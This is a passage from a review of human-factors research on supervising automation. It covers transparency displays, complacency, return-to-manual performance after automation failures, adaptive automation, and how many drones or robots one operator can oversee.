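People asked for the fuller display mainly on hard missions, where they were more likely to go wrong anyway, so the researchers couldn't fairly compare missions with and without it. The results therefore don't show that asking for an explanation is useless. The researchers also couldn't say whether participants asked too seldom. In another experiment they describe, people who could request explanations did so on 68 percent of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through every explanation, and about as accurately.

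### Six experiments together

The 2025 experiments also raised doubts about the fuller display itself. Four earlier experiments had found that it made people better at telling good advice from bad, but the first 2025 experiment found no such gain in sensitivity. Participants accepted 92 percent of correct advice with the fuller display and 88 percent with the plainer one, but they rejected slightly less of the wrong advice with the fuller display.

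The researchers dropped the mission preview and the mixed displays for the second experiment, but the result was still ambiguous. Sensitivity did not differ significantly across the three conditions (p = 0.07), though the gap between the fuller and plainer displays was in the expected direction.

Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled all six experiments. They averaged the differences between the two displays, giving more weight to the more precise results and allowing the true effect to vary from one experiment to the next. On average, the fuller display led to:

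- more correct advice accepted and higher sensitivity;
- no significant change in how much wrong advice people rejected;
- a stronger tendency to agree;
- faster correct decisions, lower workload, and higher ratings for trust and usability.

This pooled analysis is the best evidence for the central result, and it includes the failed replication. But all six experiments come from one laboratory and use much the same task. The pool also leaves out at least one unfavourable result. The experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues found worse sensitivity, so it can't be one of the four earlier experiments in the pool, which all found better sensitivity.

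Other summaries are more positive. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens that covered both normal operation and automation failures. It found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and that it made people depend more on the automation. The two conclusions are compatible, because accepting good advice more often can raise overall accuracy a great deal when most of the advice is good.

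The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* found promising effects of transparency when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it, and fewer when they only watched. Transparency increased workload in only two of the 17 experiments, so designers' worry about overload seems mostly unfounded. The review can't establish whether transparency helps people catch more errors, because participants in 11 of the experiments had no proposals to accept or reject.

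### Why don't people catch more errors?

People were reluctant to ask for the fuller display, even though it made decisions faster and the work easier. They may have been trying to avoid mental effort without realising that the display would help.

The fuller display may save effort in a way that hides errors. When the Recommender misses a storm, the bars support the wrong choice, and a green border may mark the wrong vehicle as better. Someone who reads the bars instead of working out the scores from the map will decide quickly, feel less strain and agree with the Recommender. Participants can't have done this all the time, since they still rejected nearly three quarters of the wrong advice. Eye tracking, which the researchers have called for, could show how often participants compared the bars with the map.

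A second explanation is that checking seems to have little value. Theories of monitoring predict that people look closely at information when they expect it to be useful. If a machine is usually right, they have little reason to check it, however good the display is. The results fit this idea: people rejected 76 percent of errors with the less reliable Recommender but 65 percent with the more reliable one, and the rate fell by a similar amount when the Recommender was highly confident.

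*Deciphering Automation Transparency* tested the idea more directly by removing the recommendation from half of each participant's missions. The 142 students chose vehicles with no extra information, some or a lot. Students who saw extra information were better at judging whether it was accurate when there was no recommendation, which suggests that they had studied it more closely. But they chose vehicles faster and more accurately with a recommendation, and the extra information significantly improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it.

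The evidence conflicts on whether people check more when a mistake would have worse consequences, as they should if they check when it seems worthwhile. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar vehicle task in which higher decision risk led people to check the advice more and reject more of the wrong recommendations. In their own first experiment, they used the same bonus penalties and found neither effect. Participants chose the fuller display on 40 percent of high-risk missions and 37 percent of low-risk ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

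Time pressure should matter too, because even a motivated person can't check everything in a few seconds. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, the fuller display did not reduce the harm time pressure did to participants' accuracy. In another experiment, it did not reduce the harm from a second manual task either. Operators in real control rooms often face both problems at once, so the display may help them less when they most need it.

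The third explanation, which some evidence supports, is that the participants were beginners. In the second 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, people who had the fuller display in their last 50 missions showed a moderate advantage in sensitivity over people who had the plainer one then, but there was no such advantage in the first 50 missions. Reading the bars and symbols well seems to take practice.

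With the fuller display, practice did not clearly make people better at rejecting wrong advice. More experience may only make people better at accepting good advice. The experiment lasted just two and a half hours, so it can't show what months of use would do.

Of the three explanations, the one with the most support is that checking has little value, because it accounts for the effects of reliability, confidence labels and removing the advice. This problem is also the hardest to fix, because people have less reason to look for a machine's remaining errors as it becomes more reliable, and few customers would want a less reliable machine.

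### Could better displays or training change this?

Designers can argue that these experiments tested particular displays and that a better one might help people catch errors. The first base-defence experiment supports this argument, because its participants did reject more wrong plans. The program in that experiment went wrong because it lacked information that the participants had, which may have made its errors easier to spot. Someone who knows that the commander wants to keep a road clear can see that this is missing from a list of what the program considered. In the vehicle task, finding the error may take arithmetic, and a participant who is short of time has to decide whether checking is worth the effort.

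This suggests that a display should make the machine's inputs easy to compare with what the operator knows. For instance, it could list all the weather detected on a route and mark the items the machine took into account. The list would help when the machine had detected a storm but failed to use it, but not when it had never detected the storm, because a display can't show information the system doesn't have.

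The form of the information also matters. Gegoff and her co-authors, who ran the 193-person experiment, suggest that their display saved time because it used symbols and bars, whereas earlier designs relied on text. The evidence so far supports using graphics to speed up decisions, but it doesn't show that they help people catch errors.

Training may be more promising. Before the first ship-steering experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, students learned that Caskade considered the rules of navigation along with safety and efficiency. The researchers compared them with students from an earlier experiment, whose version of the aid ignored those rules. Acceptance of turn recommendations rose from 66 to 72 percent, while acceptance of wrong advice fell from 85 to 68 percent. Explaining the aid before the task thus had the effect that Chen's group wanted from transparency.

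The comparison has serious weaknesses. The two groups took part in separate experiments, and the aid had changed between them, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement. Each student also saw only four wrong recommendations. A proper test would give everyone the same aid but explain its rules to only half of them. Researchers could also train people on the machine's typical mistakes, which might make checking more worthwhile.

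A display that helps operators may stop helping when more of the work is automated. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments on nuclear power plant control rooms, with licensed operators. In the first two, displays showed what the automation was doing to individual parts of the plant, such as a controller. Operators responded faster to problems, noticed more of them and found the work easier. In the third, an automated agent ran whole procedures, and separate screens showed its activities. The screens had no clear benefit, and the operators noticed fewer abnormal changes in the plant and checked its information less.

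## Can an operator take over when the automation fails?

Operators can often take over when automation fails, but they may miss the failure. When the automation does the whole job, operators have to notice the problem before they can take over. In some experiments, they recovered more slowly when the automation had been doing more of the work.

Researchers measure return-to-manual performance in two ways: whether the operator does by hand what the automation failed to do, and how long that takes.

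### How operators lose track of an automated job

Suppose that a program on a submarine starts classifying contacts by itself. Trouble can then build up in steps:

1. The program takes over the classifying, and the operator turns to other work, such as plotting where each contact is heading.
2. The operator checks the classifications less often, because a check rarely turns up an error.
3. The operator's situation awareness fades. They may know that there are nine contacts but not which of them changed course in the last few minutes.
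4. The program labels a warship as a fishing boat. Nothing on the screen marks the error, so the operator notices it late or not at all.
5. The operator has to classify contacts by hand again, and must first work out what each one has been doing.

Researchers describe an operator in this position as "out of the loop". *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) gives the example of the passenger ship Royal Majesty. Its crew trusted the automatic navigation too much for about a day, and the ship ran aground, which cost more than $7 million.

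The second step has two common explanations. One is underload, in which an operator with too little to do becomes less alert. The other is competition, in which the operator's remaining tasks take up the attention that the automated task used to get. The remedy for underload is to give the operator more work, while the remedy for competition is to give them less.

### The first complacency experiments

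In this research, complacency means monitoring a machine too little because of an unjustified belief that all is well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Their 40 participants used an early version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery in two experiments. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described an experiment with 24 people, apparently the first of these two, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*.

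Participants kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a gauge's pointer drifted from its normal position. The automation usually corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drift and press a key.

For one group, the automation caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, 14 for half of the group and nine for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

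The groups did about equally well in the first block. From the second block on, participants with the changing automation caught significantly more of the faults it missed, and after the fourth block they were catching more than 80 percent. Detection in the constant group stayed low, although both groups had caught most faults when they watched the gauges without help. When the researchers shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but didn't catch up.

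The researchers thought that people who use automation with constant reliability form an early opinion of it and stop revising it. Within the constant group, participants whose automation missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose automation missed two. This result fits the researchers' idea better than the common view that a good record makes people less watchful. But if the researchers divided people evenly, there were only six at each level, too few to rule out a real difference.

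The participants were also less careless than the word "complacency" suggests. The researchers had told them to focus on tracking and fuel as well as supervise the automation. At the higher reliability, the two faults the automation missed were visible for a total of at most 20 seconds in a 600-second block. To be sure of catching both, a participant had to glance at the gauges at least every ten seconds. The instructions help explain why people looked away, but not the difference between the groups, because everyone heard the same ones.

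In the other experiment, the participants' only job was to monitor the gauges. They caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. This supports competition between tasks, rather than underload, as the explanation for missed failures, at least in 30-minute sessions.

A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

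### Does more automation make recovery harder?

Many researchers expect a trade-off. A higher degree of automation should improve results while everything works and make them worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the idea, which rests largely on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them had published in 2014. ("DOA" is short for degree of automation.)

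The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems from least to most automated. They then ranked the systems by their results, treating two as tied unless they differed significantly, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that a measure always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

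| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit of automation in routine work is well supported. The drawbacks are less certain, because the evidence comes from fewer experiments and their results often conflict. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. Ranks also don't show the size of an effect, so a delay of one second counts as much as a delay of a minute.

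The meta-analysis also suggests that the worst losses come when automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. One possible reason is that people remember a situation better when they have had to choose how to respond to it. If so, a ship's air defence crew would recover better from the failure of a system that only identifies missiles than from the failure of one that also picks the interceptor. However, the −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six experiments, so it is weak support for a design rule.

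In the submarine track-management experiment in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, participants whose automation classified contacts by itself reported less workload than those who worked by hand, with no worse situation awareness and no general difficulty returning to manual work. But when the automation began to make mistakes, they were less likely to notice than people who had only received recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified contacts less accurately than people who had never had automation. Their main difficulty was noticing the failure, which a test that simply told people to take over would not have measured.

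Some researchers doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator, with software that helped them carry out procedures. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, but the researchers found no effect on workload or on how the crews handled failures. In a separate response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the meta-analysis's ranking method can support conclusions about performance.

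Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear experiment wasn't a proper test. What failed was a valve in the plant, while the software that helped the crew kept working. They also object that:

- the measure of situation awareness asked which readings mattered, instead of what those readings were at the time;
- there was no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure;
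- only eight crews worked in each order of conditions, perhaps too few to reveal a difference;
- the crews' own ratings of feeling out of the loop did rise with automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

The objection about the valve is convincing. Software that helps a crew deal with a stuck valve should make the crew better at it, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if the software went wrong. But the objection doesn't show that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. All but four of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, report that some of the laboratory results held for experts who used three levels of automation in a complex simulation, so whether a laboratory result applies to complex work may depend on the result.

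### Taking over in simulated air traffic control

One of the larger tests of recovery is an air traffic control experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. In it, 204 students had to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Over three half-hour scenarios, 30 pairs of aircraft were on course to break this rule, and another 18 pairs came close without breaking it.

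For half of the students, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths. The students still had to work out which pairs would come too close, and then send one aircraft higher. For the other half, the automation did all of this itself. In both groups, it missed the same six conflicts, two in each scenario, while the screen still showed it as active.

Both groups resolved about the same share of the missed conflicts, but students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the required separation.

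This looks like a loss of situation awareness, but Griffiths and colleagues didn't measure awareness, and other causes are possible. Students with the highlighting resolved conflicts by hand throughout the session, while the others had only the six failures to work on, so the first group had far more recent practice. They also raised more false alarms about pairs that would have passed safely, so they may have been faster because they were readier to step in, without understanding the traffic any better. Lower automation is still the safer choice if quick recovery matters most, but a designer might get some of the same benefit by giving operators regular practice.

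The researchers also wanted to know whether an operator's state could predict a missed failure. Every three minutes, the task paused and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. For each failure, the researchers took the student's last two ratings and compared them with that student's own average for the session. An increase of one point had these effects on the chance of resolving a missed conflict:

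| One point above the student's own average | Reported effect | Example: a student who would otherwise resolve 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 1.75 times less likely | 70% |
| Fatigue | 1.40 times less likely | 74% |
| Trust | 1.36 times more likely | 84% |

The last column assumes that the multiples refer to odds, as they normally do in this kind of model. A student with an 80 percent chance has odds of 4 to 1, and dividing 4 by 1.75 gives about 2.3 to 1, or a 70 percent chance. Students who were more tired than the rest of the sample also missed more conflicts. Engagement made no clear difference in the two groups combined.

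Students missed more failures when their workload was high, even in the group whose automation resolved conflicts by itself. Underload does not easily explain this result, because students who lost track of the traffic from having too little to do should have missed more failures when their workload was low.

### Can trust ratings warn of a poor takeover?

The trust result is more puzzling because the same team had reported a different result in *Return-to-Manual Performance Can Be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022). In that experiment, 102 students used only the higher degree of automation. When their trust rose above their own average, they were slower to resolve the next conflict that the automation missed. Students who trusted it a lot to begin with took 9.79 seconds longer for each extra point of trust.

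The earlier result concerns speed and the later one concerns whether students resolved the conflict at all, so the two aren't exact opposites. When the researchers analysed the two groups separately, trust predicted accuracy only in the group with the lower degree of automation. In the group that matched the earlier experiment, trust predicted neither speed nor accuracy. The 2025 experiment therefore did not replicate the earlier finding, but it didn't find the reverse under the same conditions either.

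The findings on fatigue and workload also changed. In 2022, students who were not very tired in general recovered faster as their fatigue rose, and workload had no effect. In 2025, with the higher degree of automation, workload had an effect but fatigue did not. Some of these findings may be due to chance. The main analysis in 2025 tested 24 possible effects of the ratings and found four significant ones, when about one would be expected by chance.

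The disagreement over trust is a serious problem for anyone designing a warning system. A system based on the 2022 result would alert a supervisor when an operator's trust rose. If the 2025 result is right, that system would send alerts when some operators were getting better at catching failures, and would send none when their trust fell and they were getting worse.

A rating can't show why trust has risen. An operator could move from 6 to 7 after learning which conflicts the automation tends to miss, or after no longer bothering to check it. Until researchers can tell these cases apart, trust ratings shouldn't be used alone as a warning signal. They might be more useful when combined with a record of how often the operator checks the automation, because high trust is more worrying when checks are rare. Workload is a better candidate for a warning signal, but the two experiments disagree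 about it, and few crews could stop every three minutes to fill in a form.

### Can automation hand work back before attention fades?

Adaptive automation changes how much work the machine does according to the situation or the operator's state. For example, the system might hand some of the route planning back to a drone supervisor who became drowsy, then take it back if three alarms arrived at once. The trigger can be an event in the task, a drop in performance or a body signal. In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to switch. Hinss and colleagues favour adaptive systems because people may not judge their own mental state accurately.

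Early evidence shows that switching a job between person and computer need not harm performance. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had participants do three jobs by hand for ten minutes, gave one of the jobs to the computer for the next ten, and then handed it back. Participants tracked a target and watched gauges better while the computer was doing one of their other jobs, and showed no lasting loss when they returned to manual work. The benefit shrank as they got more practice.

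But only six people had each job automated, and the switches followed a fixed timetable regardless of the participants' state. The automation also hadn't failed when participants took over. Taking back a job at a planned time is much easier than noticing that the automation has stopped doing it.

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested a system that responded to the operator's state. Fourteen professional Italian controllers each supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport for two 45-minute periods. In one period, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, a program assessed every five minutes whether the controller was alert, using brain activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. If the controller wasn't alert, the system returned some of the work to them.

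| | Automation always high | Automation adapted to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average alertness score (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of time classed as low alertness | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in alertness from first to last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 38 | 43 |

The controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner with the adaptive system. The difference in workload was not statistically significant. These results suggest that underload can be a problem when skilled people have almost nothing to do, even though competition explains the earlier experiments better.

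The experiment didn't test whether the system would help anyone take over. Di Flumeri and colleagues had no measure of how well the controllers did their job, because full automation left them no tasks that could be scored. They also didn't compare their system with one that switched at random times, a comparison they recommend for future work. Random switching would also have kept the controllers busy, so the brain recordings may have added little.

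The measures themselves were biased towards the adaptive system. At the lower level of automation, the screen displayed questions about the traffic and highlighted aircraft that the controller hadn't looked at for a while. The highlighting may account for some of the faster looks. The program was trained to recognise alertness from the first and last five minutes of a quiet monitoring task, so it may partly have detected whether the controller was doing something. If so, handing back work would raise the score almost automatically. Four of the ten authors also worked for BrainSigns, a company in the field.

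There are few other tests to draw on. For *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (2024), Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues searched for research from 2014 to 2023 and selected 133 articles to read in full. Only 13 used adaptive automation, and most of the rest were reviews or proposals for untried systems. The 13 systems were too different to compare directly how well they worked. Vogl and colleagues recommend that pilots regularly take back manual control to stay engaged, which fits the complacency results, but they compiled their recommendations by judgement.

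Designers also have to decide whether a switch should add or remove automation. The usual proposal is to add it when the operator is overloaded. This would reduce the work, but the air traffic students were most likely to miss the automation's failures when their workload was high. Operators might therefore get more automation when they are least able to supervise it. The switch may still help if it lowers workload enough, but these experiments didn't test that.

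Handing work to a tired operator is risky. Hinss and colleagues review experiments in which people switched between tasks more slowly and less accurately after an hour or more of mental work, although time to prepare made switching easier. They also describe an experiment in which professional train drivers worked simulated eight-hour shifts. Moderately tired drivers took unnecessary actions, such as braking too much, while extremely tired drivers failed to act at all. An adaptive system would therefore have to return work early and with some warning.

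A better test would compare switches triggered by the operator's state with the same number of switches at random times. Researchers would then make the automation fail without warning and measure how many operators caught the failure and how long they took to recover.

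## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

In simulator experiments, one operator has managed from one to about a dozen vehicles at once. In a 2021 field exercise, one person at a time commanded a swarm of 100 robots. The number a person can manage depends mainly on how long each vehicle can work alone and how much help it needs after that. But an operator who can keep a dozen vehicles busy may not notice when one is about to attack the wrong target.

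### The basic estimate

Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich treat neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy and define fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once.

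Suppose a drone can search for 90 seconds by itself and then needs 15 seconds of help. After helping the first drone, the operator has 90 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough time to help six others. The total is therefore seven:

vehicles = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 90 ÷ 15 + 1 = 7

In the example, each drone takes up 15 of every 105 seconds, so seven drones would keep the operator busy all the time. This works only if the operator never pauses and each drone needs help exactly when the operator finishes with the one before. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several experiments in which people did much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Four drones would keep the operator busy 57 percent of the time, and five would raise that to 71 percent.

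Interaction time is also hard to observe, because it includes thinking as well as clicking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measured how long robots stayed active and how many a person could run, then used their version of the equation to calculate the effort of each interaction.

### Adding the time that vehicles spend waiting

Real vehicles often have to wait for help. The operator may be busy with another vehicle, or may not have noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays to the interaction time:

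vehicles = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds on average, the estimate falls from seven to four (90 ÷ 30 + 1).

To find out how long vehicles wait in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Nine of the participants were military officers or officers in training. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than a real strike would. Three people used each of four kinds of decision support:

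- a table of times and targets;
- a timeline with the same information;
- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule;
- a timeline with automation that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Queues caused less delay than unnoticed problems. The average wait was 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Unnoticed problems made up 63 percent of all delay in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. The researchers counted this kind of delay only when the operator wasn't doing anything else, so these operators had time to help the drone but didn't know it needed help.

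With the delays included, the estimated capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the decision support. The group with the schedule recommendations struggled most. They fixated on smoothing out busy periods the computer had predicted and lost track of what the drones were currently doing. Each group had only three people, so any comparison between the displays is shaky. The importance of unnoticed problems is clearer, because it was similar in all four groups.

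When one drone waits while the operator helps another, the extended formula counts the same seconds twice, as waiting time for the first and interaction time for the second. Waiting time also grows with the number of vehicles, so a delay measured with four drones won't be right for seven. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction, which seems the right way to use it.

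*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its simulations of robots surveying an area, the largest workable team was always at least as big as the basic fan-out estimate, and sometimes bigger. Part of the disagreement is probably about what it means to manage a vehicle. If a surveying robot stands idle for a minute, the survey finishes a little later and an extra robot may still be worth having, whereas a drone that waits for a minute near an air defence battery may not survive. The order in which the operator helps the robots also matters, as the simulated robots covered ground much faster under a better scheduling rule than when the operator helped whichever had waited longest.

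### What happened in the simulators

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compares earlier experiments by the largest number of vehicles one operator handled effectively. Every experiment used some kind of autopilot, so no operator flew several aircraft by hand.

Operators managed only one or two vehicles when they had to do much of the navigation or sensor work themselves. Operators managed four or five when the automation proposed routes and actions for their approval. In the experiments with eight to twelve vehicles, the automation navigated on its own or acted unless the operator objected.

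The trend is believable, but the numbers are rough. The researchers assigned levels of automation afterwards to experiments that were not designed to compare them. Most of those experiments relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable, and nearly all used identical vehicles.

The figure of twelve came from an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain on retargeting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When a new target appeared, participants had to choose a missile to redirect, while chat messages interrupted them. Under time pressure, they often picked an adequate missile instead of the best one.

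*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, puts the limit in the same experiment at 16 missiles. The two figures would be consistent if operators coped with 12 and began to fail at 16. Cummings helped run the experiment, so 12 is the safer number to use. Either way, a missile in flight is unusually easy to supervise because it flies itself, does not return, and leaves the operator little to decide except where it should go.

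The Army review also covers experiments by Trouvain and Wolf, by Galster and colleagues, and by Wang, Lewis and colleagues, as well as Olsen and Wood's tests of their equation. Each study varied the number of vehicles or looked for the largest useful number.

| Researchers | Task | Vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouvain and Wolf | Inspecting sites with ground robots | 2, 4 or 8 | More inspections with four than with two, but no further gain with eight |
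| Galster and colleagues | Choosing targets with drones | 4, 6 or 8 | Target choice suffered slightly, but a second monitoring task went clearly worse with eight |
| Wang and colleagues | Searching for victims with robots | 4, 8 or 12 | Participants found the most victims with eight |
| Olsen and Wood | Searching for targets with robots | Up to 18 | Fan-out of up to nine in open surroundings and five in cluttered ones |

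The limit therefore depends partly on the task. The same robots had a fan-out of nine or five depending on how much was in their way, and Galster's participants found that the number of targets added more to their workload than the number of drones did.

Performance also suffers before total output drops. When Trouvain and Wolf increased the number of robots from two to four, participants completed more inspections, but each robot waited more than twice as long for the operator after reaching its site. The longer wait would be acceptable to a commander who wants many sites inspected, but perhaps not to one who needs a quick answer about a particular building.

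The evidence is less clear on whether operators should approve each action or only veto bad ones. Ruff and colleagues tested both methods with up to four drones. In their 2002 study, operators who approved each action destroyed more targets per missile and kept their drones safer. The two methods gave similar results in their 2004 study, partly because participants hardly used the automation.

A mixed group of vehicles might be harder to supervise than identical ones because each type has its own tasks and problems. The Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles (RESCHU) is a simulator for studying such groups. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a version called RESCHU SP and models the work as tasks queuing for human and automated "servers", like customers in a bank. Designers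 can then track how much work is waiting for each person, whichever vehicle it came from.

Operator overload may also be predictable as it happens. In one simulation where drones took damage whenever they crossed a hazard area, researchers used time pressure and the operator's eye movements to predict when the operator would fail to steer a drone clear. Warnings based on this model halved the damage rate. This is consistent with Cummings and Mitchell's finding of long delays that operators didn't notice, because the warnings direct the operator to the vehicle that needs help. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) likewise worked on calculating how much performance suffers when an operator attends to the wrong robot.

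### Calling plays

An operator can also supervise more vehicles by giving fewer, broader instructions. In control by plays, the operator calls a named manoeuvre, as a coach does in American football, and the system fills in the details. For example, an operator defending a base might call a play to inspect the north gate. The software would then choose a suitable vehicle and plan its route, and the operator could change either.

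Plays greatly increase the basic estimate. If a play takes 20 seconds to call and occupies a group of four drones for 90 seconds, the operator could manage five groups (90 ÷ 20 + 1 = 5.5), or 20 drones, compared with seven drones instructed one at a time. However, a mistake in the play would send all four drones in a group to the wrong place.

In an experiment described in the Army review, Squire and colleagues tested a simple form of this idea in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants who could choose between ready-made sequences of actions and steering robots from point to point finished their missions faster than those with less flexible controls. Switching between tasks still slowed their responses by several seconds, especially when automation was involved. Ready-made sequences reduce the number of instructions, but the operator still has to work out what is going on every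 time they return to a group.

The best-known control station built around plays is IMPACT, which Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) describe in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*. One operator uses it to defend a military base with a mix of air, ground and sea vehicles, the same kind of mission that Mercado's and Stowers's groups used in their transparency experiments. The software selects vehicles, plans routes and recommends courses of action. Draper and colleagues report that operators could manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively with it.

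That is about as many as in the missile experiment, but the vehicles were more varied and the mission was more complicated, so the result is more impressive. However, the result is for the whole IMPACT station, which combines plays with automatic planning and new displays, so we can't tell from it how much the plays contributed.

IMPACT also has a task manager, which lists jobs in two queues, one for the operator and one for the software. Some jobs come from chat messages that the software reads. A "working agreement" sets out in advance which jobs the software may take and under what conditions. The operator can also move jobs between the queues or add new ones. The task manager is meant to help operators remember what they still have to do after an interruption.

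The software can misread a chat message and create the wrong job. The operator can catch the error by comparing the queue with the chat, but that means going back to the messages that the task manager was supposed to track for them. The queue also shows the status of each job without the full reasoning behind the software's choices, so an operator could see that a patrol was under way without knowing that it had started for a bad reason.

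In larger operations, several operators would share a group of vehicles. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) looked at plays in that setting, where a vehicle one operator wants may already be busy with another operator's play.

### Supervising a swarm

In a swarm, the operator mostly directs groups and leaves individual robots to the software. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their evidence comes from a November 2021 military exercise at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, the last in a programme run by the US research agency DARPA.

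The swarm consisted of small ground robots and drones that cost about $750 to $3,900 each, and it could include simulated vehicles. Two trained commanders took shifts. The one on duty wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site, and could not see the robots directly. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan with several phases, such as gathering information, finding an important target and securing it.

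During the mission, the commander started parts of the plan or ordered tactics such as "Surveil", which sends drones to photograph a building. The software could pick nearby vehicles with the right cameras, and the robots planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take its place automatically. These tactics are much like plays but use more vehicles.

The researchers estimated the commanders' workload from sensor recordings and a model of visual demand. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 percent were in the overload range. That is about 390 estimates, which may be why the paper's abstract describes the commander as crossing the overload threshold "frequently". The commanders still completed their missions.

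This is strong evidence, from real equipment outdoors, that a trained person can run a mission with a very large group of robots. But there were only two commanders, both from the team that developed the system, and Adams and colleagues were also on that team. A less practised commander might have found it much harder.

The exercise also removed one of the hardest parts of the job, telling fighters from civilians. The commanders didn't have to catch robots confusing the two, because printed tags represented enemies, civilians and explosives, and a robot that read a tag could look up what it stood for. Robots also sometimes lost contact with the base station when buildings blocked the signal, and the commander couldn't have stopped them during that time.

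Other research on swarms concerns what the operator sees, hears and feels. According to the Army review, Haas and colleagues designed a display for a swarm of 40 small aircraft and tested it with US Marines. The Marines detected events faster and reported less workload when the display added sound and vibration to the pictures.

Neglect time may not make sense for some swarms. The basic estimate assumes that a vehicle performs worse the longer the operator ignores it, but some swarms need time to settle into a formation after an instruction. Operators can do better by leaving these swarms alone for a while, because stepping in too early may disrupt a formation that was about to settle.

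### Does a count of vehicles measure oversight?

The number of vehicles one person can handle is a reasonable measure of how much work they can get done, but a poor measure of oversight, because the fastest way to handle more vehicles is to check each one less.

The basic estimate has this problem because it favors operators who check less carefully. If the operator in the first example stops checking the drones' proposals and simply approves them, interaction time might fall from 15 seconds to 7.5, which would raise the estimate from seven drones to 13.

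Something similar happened in the drone simulation. When Cummings and Mitchell added waiting times, estimated capacity fell least for the automation that fired unless the operator vetoed it. But the Army review describes another paper by the same two researchers, from 2006, that compared the same kinds of automation, again with four drones. Operators with the veto system wrongly destroyed more targets than those with less automation, even though it would look like the best design on capacity alone.

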